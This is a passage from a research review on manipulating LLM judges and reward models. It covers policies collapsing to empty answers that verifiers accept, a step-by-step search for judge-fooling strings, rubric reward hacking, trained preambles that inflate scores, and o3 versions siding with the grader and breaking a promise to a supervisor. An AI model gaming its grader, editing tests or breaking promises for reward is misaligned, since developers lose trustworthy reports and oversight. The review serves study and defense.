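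The researchers traced the preferences to ordinary features of the text. The most important by far was how closely a letter matched the job advertisement, followed by how easy it was to read. Measurable features like these explained almost exactly as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did. This makes it less likely that the models recognize their own writing in some hidden way, the mechanism Xu and colleagues suggest.

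The study holds the candidate fixed but not the quality of the letter, so some letters may well score higher because they are better, for example because they address the advertised job in readable sentences. The two lowest-scoring writers were both small models that can run on a laptop, and they may just write worse. Pagan and colleagues argue that applicants who can't pay for a better model lose out through no fault of their own. That would be unfair even if the scores accurately reflected the letters' quality, because the employer is using the letters to choose a person.

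## Models trained against the judge that rewards them

Training changes the model that does the writing, making the kinds of answers that score well more likely, whereas an applicant who has a chatbot rewrite a cover letter changes only one text. The model being trained, called the *policy*, can learn to produce manipulative text even though nobody asked for any.

### From preferences to a score

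To turn people's choices between pairs of answers into scores, developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer *x* to answer *y* is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

*P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(c, x) − s(c, y))))*

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula doesn't distinguish between reasons for a choice, so if people tended to prefer long answers, the reward model will tend to give long answers higher scores.

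Training then pushes the policy towards high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Let *π(x | c)* be the probability that the policy gives answer *x* to request *c*, and *π₀(x | c)* the probability before training. The aim is to raise the average, over the policy's own answers, of

*s(c, x) − β · log(π(x | c) / π₀(x | c))*

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and *β* sets the price of drift. The best possible policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

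*π₀(x | c) · exp(s(c, x) / β)*

Suppose an answer has a plain version and a flattering one. The flattering one scores a point higher, and the untrained model picks it 1% of the time. The ideal policy picks it 36% of the time with *β* at 0.25, and more than 99% of the time with *β* at 0.1. The penalty slows the spread of a winning quirk and keeps the model from producing very improbable text, but it doesn't depend on whether the quirk makes answers better, because the objective doesn't include the quality *q*.

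A model can learn to fool its judge without anyone intending it. In GRPO, a common training method, the model being trained writes several answers to the same question, and the update favors those that scored above the group's average. A quirk that fools the judge first appears by chance, and training then reinforces it just as it would reinforce a correct step in a proof.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the classic measurement of this problem in 2023. They optimized against one reward model and tracked the score from a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality. According to the summary in *RubricArmor* (2026), optimizing past a certain point lowered the gold score, an effect researchers call over-optimization.

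Such a decline needs a cause beyond luck, such as a reward model that overrates features that make answers worse, like padding that buries the useful sentence. In the earlier calculation with 25 versions, the errors were unrelated to quality, so choosing among more versions never made the winner worse on average.

### Near-empty answers marked correct

Flattery and padding seem less dangerous when the right answer is known. In one common setup for mathematics and factual questions, the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. The policy receives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

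Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered a flaw in this setup when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its drift from the starting model rose sharply. It had stopped solving problems and wrote only the opening of a solution, such as a heading or a statement that it would reason step by step. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, kept marking these openings as correct.

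The researchers then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and the word for "solution" in several languages. The questions came from five sets, three of them in mathematics. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|
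| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 58% of the problems in a high-school mathematics set, its highest rate. This is strange, because Zheng and colleagues' null model needed an elaborate fake form to win its comparisons.

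Judges may give these false positives because they solve the question themselves instead of assessing the response. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues describes this tendency, which is stronger in larger models. Such a judge would find that its own solution matches the reference answer and mark the response correct. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5 72B's average false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on high-school mathematics. It fell only from 62% to 50% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, so this explanation can't account for all the false positives.

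Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5 72B's average from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 13% to 40%. On grade-school arithmetic, the smaller model went from 13% to 88%. This may be because reasoning gives the judge more of a chance to solve the problem itself.

Model size had no simple effect on false positives either. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty responses, but it hardly agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on ordinary answers and so was useless as a judge. The models with 7 to 14 billion parameters agreed well with GPT-4o and had fairly low false-positive rates. The rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

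Zhao and colleagues fixed the flaw by retraining, at least for these ten responses. They took 20,000 answers written by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Master-RM, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined data, had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. None of the ten test responses appeared in its training data.

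### A search for text that a policy might write

Ten hand-picked responses can't show how many such weaknesses a judge has. The token searches used in JudgeDeceiver can find more, but they produce strings that a policy would almost never write. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) therefore searched only among probable text.

Their method uses the fact that a yes-or-no verdict depends on two numbers. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Let *z(no)* and *z(yes)* be the logits of the two possible verdicts. Their difference is

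*F = z(no) − z(yes)*

and the judge says yes whenever *F* is below zero. Both logits come from the same list of numbers, the model's final internal state *h*, so *F* is simply a weighted sum of the entries of *h*. A response wins if it moves that sum across zero, whether or not it contains an answer. The search goes as follows:

1. Give the judging model a question and a cue for the last step of a solution, and list the 300 tokens it considers most likely to come next.
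2. Extend each with its own likely next tokens, and keep the 200 most probable pairs. Continue up to seven tokens, keeping fewer strings at each length.
3. Put every string found on the way into the full judging prompt as the response, and keep those that bring *F* below zero.
4. Repeat this for 50 questions, and rank the strings by the number of questions on which they work.

The search takes 30 to 40 minutes on a single graphics processor for one judge and one question set. It uses no gradients and no examples of earlier attacks.

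The most natural of these strings had a perplexity between 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for strings from the gradient search GCG. The natural strings are therefore much more likely to appear during training. Perplexity is an average per token, so a three-token string with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of one in a thousand, and a policy would begin about eight of 8,000 answers with it. At a perplexity of a million, the probability is one in 10¹⁸. These estimates are rough because Li and colleagues measured perplexity with one fixed model and prompt, and a policy in training uses neither.

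### Replacing an answer or adding to it

Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose judges on four question sets. When a string replaced the whole answer, the false-positive rate was above 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations. Zhao and colleagues' ten responses had average false-positive rates of 54% to 72% on three of the sets and 97% on the fourth.

The comparison favors the new strings because a question counts as a success if any string in the pool works on it, and the pools hold hundreds of strings. For Llama 3.3 70B on high-school mathematics, all 936 strings together covered 99.9% of the questions, but the best single string covered 33%. The top ten together covered 62%, compared with 68% for the ten hand-picked responses. In that case, at least, the search found more weaknesses but no stronger ones. Across all the tests, the median single string worked on 30% of questions.

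Judges also rarely receive empty answers. A more realistic test used a wrong answer in a plausible closing sentence, with a string added at the end. The table compares the results of the two tests, averaged over the four question sets. Both columns again count a question if any string works on it.

| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, trained to check answers | 86.3% | 58.1% |
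| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Master-RM | 5.8% | 0% |

Without any added string, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers. The strings therefore do affect how judges rate real content, but most judges still reject a wrong answer when the text contains one.

The judges that failed did so for different reasons. Many of the strings contain markers that separate turns in a chat, or words such as "answer" and "yes". In a separate replacement test, Li and colleagues used strings found on other model families, excluding any that contained these markers or words. Omni-Judge's false-positive rate fell from 30% to 1%, so an operator could protect it largely by stripping the markers from its input. Qwen3 30B's rate fell only from 98% to 95%. Qwen3 30B also accepted a single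 ordinary word of agreement, followed by a comma, as the answer to between 50% and 87% of the questions in each set, and no filter can remove ordinary words without damaging honest answers.

### A doubtful transfer to a larger reward model

Li and colleagues also report that strings found on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 worked on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores responses from 1 to 5. Among responses that people had rejected, 37.7% scored 4 or 5 without a string and 80.9% did with one. The second figure is an average of the best result at each string length from two to seven tokens.

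This figure is hard to trust. The paper defines the rate at each length as a share of 100 responses, so each rate should be a whole percentage. But the six printed rates include 74.1%, 64.5% and 83.3%, and each of the six equals 20 divided by the number of strings tested at that length. They look more like shares of strings than of responses, and if so, they can't be compared with the 37.7%. The average score rose from 2.68 to 4.16, so something probably transferred, but how much is unclear. Both models also belong to the Llama family.

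### Hardening a judge with its own weaknesses

The strings can also serve as training data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned judges on 10,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong ones that included the strings, and then tested them on strings found with other model families. Qwen3 30B's false-positive rate fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, but Omni-Judge's did not improve, going from 30.4% to 32.3%.

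Most of Omni-Judge's training strings were of two kinds. When the researchers sorted them into nine kinds by their surface features and gave each kind equal weight, the rate fell to 10.0%. Training on only ten strings, with at least one from each kind, lowered it to 4.0%. But with 50 strings chosen in a similar way, the rate was 99.9%, far worse than with no training. Li and colleagues blame the mix, since 41 of the 50 came from the two common kinds. They may be right, but each figure comes from a single training run, and such a large swing suggests that the outcome also depends on luck.

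A later search with a different random selection of questions found 3,954 new strings. The hardened Qwen3 30B accepted them on 10% of questions, and the better version of Omni-Judge accepted them on 12%. Hardening held up fairly well, though the earlier figure of 0.4% for Qwen3 was too low. The hardened judges still accepted nearly every correct answer.

### Training runs with and without collapse

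Li and colleagues also tested whether a policy would find such weaknesses in a judge without being given the strings. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems. Qwen3 30B judged the answers and gave the rewards, either in its original form or hardened with the simple recipe. They did ten training runs with each version of the judge, and the policy wrote 8,000 answers per run. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong answers.

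With the original judge, five of the ten runs collapsed, and the judge approved an average of 655 errors per run. With the hardened judge, none collapsed and the average was 42. On grade-school arithmetic, three of ten runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the hardened one. The number of approved errors varied widely between runs. In one arithmetic run, the original judge approved 5,629 wrong answers, while the median run had 86.

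In one of the collapsed runs, for example, the policy wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps. Its answers then shortened quickly, and by step 170 it was submitting empty answers and receiving full rewards. Over the 20 runs with the original judge, 88% of the wrong answers the judge approved were empty.

Li and colleagues present these results as evidence that policies converge on the strings their search finds, which seems too strong. A few hundred approved errors did resemble the chat markers in the pool, but the main trick was the empty answer, which is closer to Zhao and colleagues' blank space. More encouragingly, hardening the judge against the strings also cut the empty answers from 11,594 to 74. In two of the ten mathematics runs with the hardened judge, however, the policy still degenerated, with its answers shrinking to an average of under 30 words.

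Runs with other judges suggest that testing a judge with fixed strings is a poor way to predict how it will hold up in training. General-Verifier looked safest in the replacement tests, with false-positive rates below 4%, but all five runs that used it for rewards collapsed. When a solution broke off before the answer, General-Verifier supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then approved it. Omni-Judge looked most exposed when strings followed a wrong answer, but the run with it did not collapse, because the small policy never wrote the chat markers that fool it. A judge's weakness matters in training when it can be triggered by text close to what the policy already writes.

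A better policy may also exploit the judge less because it can solve more of the problems. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original Qwen3 judge, the judge approved between 96 and 191 errors in each of three runs. The larger model solved more of the problems and still exploited the judge, though less than the smaller one did.

### Rubrics as rewards

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice or writing fiction, have no reference answer. For these, developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. A policy may then exploit the judge's marking mistakes or criteria the rubric leaves out.

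In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known weakness in the reward to watch a policy find it. They added 0.5 to a rubric score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as specific words, a blessing, a particular format or self-praise. They trained the policy, Qwen3 4B, on the sum and separately tracked the rubric score without the bonus. They tried four features on each of two tasks, instruction following and health questions.

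The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, after which its total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the instruction task, this began after 116 training steps for specific words, 301 for format and 478 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues link the timing to how often a feature already occurred in good answers early in training. Ordinary training reinforces features that tend to accompany good answers, so the policy produces them more often and soon receives the bonus. Six cases are too few to establish this, but it fits how General-Verifier and Omni-Judge behaved as rewards.

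Training with the self-praise bonus made the model worse on a health benchmark. It scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the model trained on the clean score. But several of the affected models lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge rewards the same tricks. If so, developers who check a trained model with a similar judge could miss the damage.

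Real judges have biases that nobody planted, and these are harder to trace. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on rewards from either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly ticked but all three checkers rejected.

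With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of apparent progress that was false rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They marked a criterion with several parts as met when the response met only some of them, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted text that was merely on the right topic.

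A better judge did not solve the whole problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three frontier models to compare answers from before and after training. The models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

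The rubrics are a plausible reason for this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Penalties are harder to write because it's nearly impossible to list every way an answer could go wrong. The policy learned to write long answers full of claims, some of them false. This evidence is correlational, however, and the verdict against the trained model comes from other language models, with no human comparison of the answers.

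The researchers also tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less probability it assigned to those answers when the rubric was hidden. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write answers that meet the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped narrowing around when the frontier models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept climbing.

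*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking by a gap between two judges' scores that widens during training, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. To counter it, *Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of the rubric at every step, so that the policy doesn't keep optimizing the same list of criteria.

### A model that writes instructions for another model

Someone can also use this kind of training deliberately to beat a judge. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate model to write a preamble, a set of instructions placed before each question. The answering model followed the preamble, a judge scored the answer from 1 to 10, and they used that score to train the preamble writer.

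For each question, the writer produced two preambles, *p* and *p′*, which led to answers with scores *R* and *R′*. Training reduced the loss

*(R − R′ − β · [log(π(p)/π₀(p)) − log(π(p′)/π₀(p′))])²*

This is another form of the objective with the drift penalty. The loss is zero for every pair exactly when each preamble's probability is proportional to *π₀(p) · exp(R/β)*. Alazraki and colleagues set *β* low, which favored high scores over fluent preambles. Some of the preambles for Llama repeated the same phrases but still raised the scores.

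| Answering model | Unaided | Best of five other attacks | Trained preambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.61 | 7.93 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 7.95 | 8.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.17 | 8.22 |

The other attacks changed finished answers, for instance by adding an invented citation or a claim that most people liked the answer. The trained preambles clearly beat these attacks for the two Command models, but the difference for Llama is within the noise. Preambles trained with Command R+ as the judge also raised Command R7B's score from 7.58 to 8.07 when GPT-3.5 was the judge. Preamble writers trained for one answering model usually helped the others.

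The attack is hard to spot because nobody edits the answer afterwards. Seven annotators who knew about the possible attacks flagged 5 of the 25 answers written with preambles and 4 of the 25 ordinary ones. A perplexity filter missed 90% of the answers written with preambles.

It is unclear whether all the higher scores are undeserved. Some of the largest gains were in mathematics and reasoning, where Command R7B's accuracy stayed at 25%. The answers had gained headings and tidier paragraphs, so this looks like manipulation through layout, one of the stylistic biases that BITE exploits. Nobody measured quality on open-ended questions, where the preamble may have improved the answers by making them better organized.

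### Learning to side with the grader

A policy that submits empty answers may have learned only a habit that the grader rewarded. It could also have learned the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two are hard to tell apart during training. A model that sincerely follows its developers' wishes is also hard to distinguish from them, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

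Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these possibilities by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which stated that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer double ones. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

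*gap = (share of single quotes, first copy) − (share of single quotes, second copy)*

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences. Documents describing only the grader would not be enough, because a model that tries to please users might infer that users share the grader's taste. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize a test and change its behavior.

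They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. This rise was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two. Little changed in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

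A further experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. After documents stating that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. After documents stating the reverse, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

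The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents about finished tasks made it less honest. Reading that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior. That is still worrying, because it suggests that the late version's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On short coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b before that training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

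If developers repair a judge one weakness at a time, a policy with a single bad habit loses its advantage once that weakness is fixed, but a policy that tracks its grader would look for whatever the repaired judge rewards. The study doesn't show that this happens, because its documents told the models what the grader rewarded, so they had nothing to discover. The evidence of a rise during training also comes from a single run of one model family.

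## Transfer to other models, prompts and settings

A chatbot in training gets its scores from the same judge it is being optimized for, but most other writers prepare a text on one system and submit it to another. For example, a vendor may tune a tool description with an open model, but the agents that later read it run on a different model, with a different prompt and other tools in the list. How well the description works with those agents depends on *transfer*, the success of a text or method on something it was not made for.

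Four things can change between testing an optimized text and submitting it. The operator's prompt may differ, for example in how it lays out the list of products. The judging model may also differ. The query or the competitors may change, as when a shopper wants a quiet blender instead of a cheap one and two new brands have entered the list. The text may also move to another setting, as when a sentence of praise from a product page is reused in a résumé. Several of these usually change at once, which makes it hard to tell why a text stopped working.

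A text transfers if the same words win again on a new system, while a method transfers if running it again there finds new words that win. Job applicants who can't query an employer's software need the text itself to transfer, but a seller who can query the new ranker needs only the method to transfer. Transfer of a text is also better evidence than transfer of a method that two judges share a weakness.

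### How much of a lucky score carries over

The earlier arithmetic about choosing the best of 25 versions extends to a second judge. Let *e₁* and *e₂* be the errors that two judges make on the same version of a text. Suppose both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and let *r* be their correlation, which is 1 if the judges make identical errors and 0 if their errors are unrelated. Then

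*E[e₂ | e₁] = r · e₁*

If the first judge overrates a version by one point, the second overrates it by *r* points on average. The writer chose the version using only the first judge's scores, so the expected gain on the second judge is *r* times the gain on the first. With 25 equally good versions and a standard deviation of 0.5, the gain on the first judge was about 1 point, so the gain on the second is about 0.2 points if *r* is 0.2 and about 0.6 points if *r* is 0.6.

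Real improvements carry over in full to a second judge that scores the same quality. When quality varied as much as the errors did, the best-scoring of 25 versions scored about 1.4 points above the average one, and half of that gain came from better text. With *r* at 0.2, the second judge would score that version about 0.84 points above the average one, and most of that gain would come from better text. Good transfer alone is therefore not a sign of manipulation.

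Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose between a good and a bad response to the same prompt, then measured how correlated their errors were. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models. It was 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although three different companies make them and each was right more than 90% of the time. Between a frontier model and a small open one, it was 0.07.

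*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models' ratings of résumés with human ratings. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating counts as an error that both models share. Kim and colleagues agree with Hossain and colleagues that more accurate models have more errors in common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of ordinary LLM judges also correlate with those of decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge.

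Shared errors matter most to people who submit the same text many times. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every employer had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, so errors don't explain the whole difference. Still, an applicant whose wording one model overrates can expect some other models to overrate it too.

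None of these values can go directly into the formula, because they describe errors across different questions or applicants, and the formula needs errors across different versions of one text. The tool descriptions in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, tuned on Llama 3.3 70B, did just as well on GPT-5, whereas a correlation of 0.07 in the formula would make a small open model nearly useless as a stand-in for a frontier model. Llama 3.3 70B is larger than the open models in the correlation study, which is part of the explanation. A more basic reason is that a recommendation added to a description appeals to a preference many models have, even if they make different mistakes on hard questions, so it is not a random draw.

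Token search looks for strings that have extreme effects on one model under one prompt. The same strings may have no effect on another model or under another prompt.

### Fifteen methods under an unseen prompt

*GEO-BENCH*, by Nimase and colleagues, has the broadest comparison of how well methods still work when the prompt changes. It combines five existing collections into 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products. Each of the 729 items serves as the target in turn.

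The 15 methods differ in how much access to the ranker they need. Kumar and Lakkaraju's suffixes, RAF and StealthRank are token searches that use its weights. In two other methods, a language model writes a persuasive addition. One makes a single attempt, while the other, Pfrommer and colleagues' tree search, tests each version on the ranker. The remaining ten are rewriting styles that GPT-4o-mini applies without access to the ranker.

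The token searches used the prompts their developers released, so the final test used a prompt that was not part of the search. The tree search queried the deployed system, so its prompt was the same in the search and the test. The table shows the gain in rank as a share of the largest possible gain, for the main ranker (Llama 3.1 8B) and four others that scored the same texts. The last column is for a cross-encoder, a smaller model that scores each item separately by reading it together with the query.

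| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's suffixes (30 targets) | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.015 |
| RAF | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.046 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.115 |
| Single attempt by a language model | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.135 |
| Summary for a language-model reader | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.146 | 0.079 | 0.288 |
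| Added statistics | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.149 | 0.048 | −0.029 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.071 | −0.103 |
| All styles combined | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Tree search on Llama | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.096 | 0.129 |

On Llama, the token searches did worst, although they had the most access to the model. In a list of ten, they moved a product up by at most 0.3 places on average, compared with 0.7 to 1.1 places for the six strongest rewriting styles and 1.6 for the tree search. The tree search also moved 24% of the targets from a lower place to first, while no token search did so for more than 10%. Feedback probably explains the tree search's lead, because the single attempt used the same attacking model and gained less than a third as much. Greater effort doesn't explain it, since the tree search used less computing time than RAF or StealthRank.

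Nimase and colleagues suggest that persuasive content survives a change of prompt better than optimized tokens do. That seems right, but they can't establish it from their main comparison because they never ran a token search on the deployed prompt. The weak results also depend partly on how they averaged the scores. RAF gained 0.18 on the largest collection but lowered the target's rank on two smaller ones. Weighting every target equally, instead of every collection, raises RAF's average from 0.026 to 0.097, which is better than the single attempt by a language model.

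A second test kept the texts and the model fixed and changed only the evaluation script. With StealthRank's own script, its suffixes had an average gain of 0.25 on Llama 3.1 8B. Under the shared protocol, the same suffixes had an average gain of 0.05. On one collection, the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03. The two scripts differ in the wording of the query, the layout of the product list, the number of shuffled orders and the chat template (the markers around each message).

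Nimase and colleagues did not test these differences separately, but another of their results suggests that the chat template is an unlikely cause. StealthRank's script used a template meant for an older Llama model. When Nimase and colleagues repeated the search with the correct template, the new suffixes gained 0.031, no better than the 0.05 gained by the old ones. This is weak evidence because each search was run only once.

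Token searches can produce strings that still work under a new prompt if the search itself includes enough variation. The null model's prefix was optimized on paraphrased prompts and still worked on the original, and shuffling the catalogs during the search made Kumar and Lakkaraju's suffixes less dependent on product order. A search that uses only one prompt and one order doesn't penalize strings that depend on them.

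### The same texts on other models

The texts in *GEO-BENCH* transferred fairly well between language models. Across 15 variants of the methods, the rank correlation between any two of the four LLM rankers was 0.84 to 0.94, so a method that did well on one usually did well on the others. The size of the gain was less consistent, and the combined style gained 3.4 times as much on Mistral as on GPT-4o-mini, the ranker that was hardest to influence. Additions from the tree search on Llama kept their full gain on Mistral but lost about a tenth of it on Qwen and almost half on GPT-4o-mini. By contrast, BITE's edited answers often failed on a second judge.

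The cross-encoder ranked the methods quite differently from the LLM rankers, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.59. Added quotations helped on every language model but lowered the product by about 0.9 places on the cross-encoder. The best method on the cross-encoder was a summary at the top of the description, which repeats the product type and so resembles the query. StealthRank's garbled suffixes also did better on the cross-encoder than on any language model, possibly because they repeat words such as "blender". Apparently, the cross-encoder responds mainly to overlap with the query, while language models also respond to signs of authority.

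Adding material related to the query might then work on both kinds of ranker. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write such material. They generated sentences meant to promote a document, inserted them at several positions and recorded how far the document moved in a ranker's list. They fine-tuned the model on these records, then trained it further to prefer the sentences with larger gains. The finished model writes a new sentence for each query and document without consulting the ranker. Bigdeli and colleagues report that its sentences promoted documents on cross-encoders, embedding models and LLM rankers.

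Strings found on other models can work even where a direct search on the target model fails. *AdvJudge-Zero* searched among Omni-Judge's own likely outputs and found 526 strings that the judge accepted as correct, but 491 of them contained the right answer, and each of the other 35 worked on only one question. Strings found on other models did far better on Omni-Judge.

A string's failure to transfer is weak evidence that a judge is safe. The borrowed strings rarely worked on General-Verifier, but a different attack, which inserted template text, succeeded against it on 32% of high-school mathematics problems.

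### New queries and new competitors

Each text in *GEO-BENCH* was tested only on the query and against the competitors it was written for, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a text still works when these change. Studies of tool selection test this better. For example, ToolHijacker's tool descriptions were chosen for most requests that had not been used to optimize them.

*GEO-BENCH* shows how methods fare across catalogs. The tree search gained 0.32 on the largest collection, while no method gained more than 0.07 on the three catalogs of the smallest. The order of the methods also changed, with rank correlations of 0.39 to 0.89 between pairs of collections, mostly lower than those between LLM rankers. A seller choosing a method may therefore learn more from tests on similar products than from tests on the model being targeted. However, the smaller collections have only three to six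 lists each, so some of this disagreement is noise.

### One passage on eleven models

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested simple insertions on three kinds of model used in search. They tested five retrievers, four rerankers (which score a query and a passage together), and two language models prompted to grade a passage's relevance from 0 to 3, as a human assessor would.

One attack inserted the query into a passage of randomly chosen words. The other inserted an unrelated sentence, such as one an advertiser might want people to see, into a passage that answered the query. The table covers only insertions at the start of the passage. For retrievers and rerankers, it shows how often the altered passage ranked first, with the range across models. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, it shows how often the altered passage got the top grade of 3.

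| Inserted text | Retrievers | Rerankers | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, once, in random words | 0.4–20% | 5–17% | 0% | 0% |
| Query, three times, in random words | 23–48% | 20–39% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentence, in a relevant passage from the collection | 3–10% | 0–7% | 53% | 23% |
| Sentence, in a relevant passage by GPT-4o, about 100 words | 15–39% | 25–54% | 99% | 0.4% |

The last row comes closest to a test of one text on many judges, since all eleven models received the same generated passages. Llama's low figure is a little misleading, because Llama gave 95% of those passages at least a 2. The columns are not comparable with each other, because a passage must beat every rival to come first, while any number of passages can get a 3.

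The sentence attack adds an unrelated sentence to a passage that does answer the query, so it also isn't quite manipulation in the sense used here. A grade of 2 may be fair for a good answer with one stray sentence. The query attack is a clearer failure, since random words can't answer the query.

The details of these results suggest at least two different faults, though Tamber and Lin see a general weakness of language models in any role. Repeating the query helped the attack against retrievers and rerankers but did nothing against GPT-4o. Moving the stray sentence from the start to the end made the attack more effective on every retriever and reranker, but lowered GPT-4o's rate of top grades from 53% to 31%. Adding a second stray sentence lowered the passage's rank on retrievers and rerankers but made no real difference to GPT-4o. All five retrievers ranked passages with a hateful sentence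 first slightly more often than those with a random one, whereas GPT-4o gave the top grade to 41% of passages with a hateful sentence and 63% of those with a random one.

### One problem or two

In a 2026 paper on text-scoring models, Tamber and colleagues argue that researchers should study attacks on retrievers, rerankers and reward models together. Attacks that different communities developed for chatbots, classifiers and search engines often share one idea, such as using gradients to choose which token to swap. They argue that studying each application alone hides these similarities and leads to defenses that stop only one attack method.

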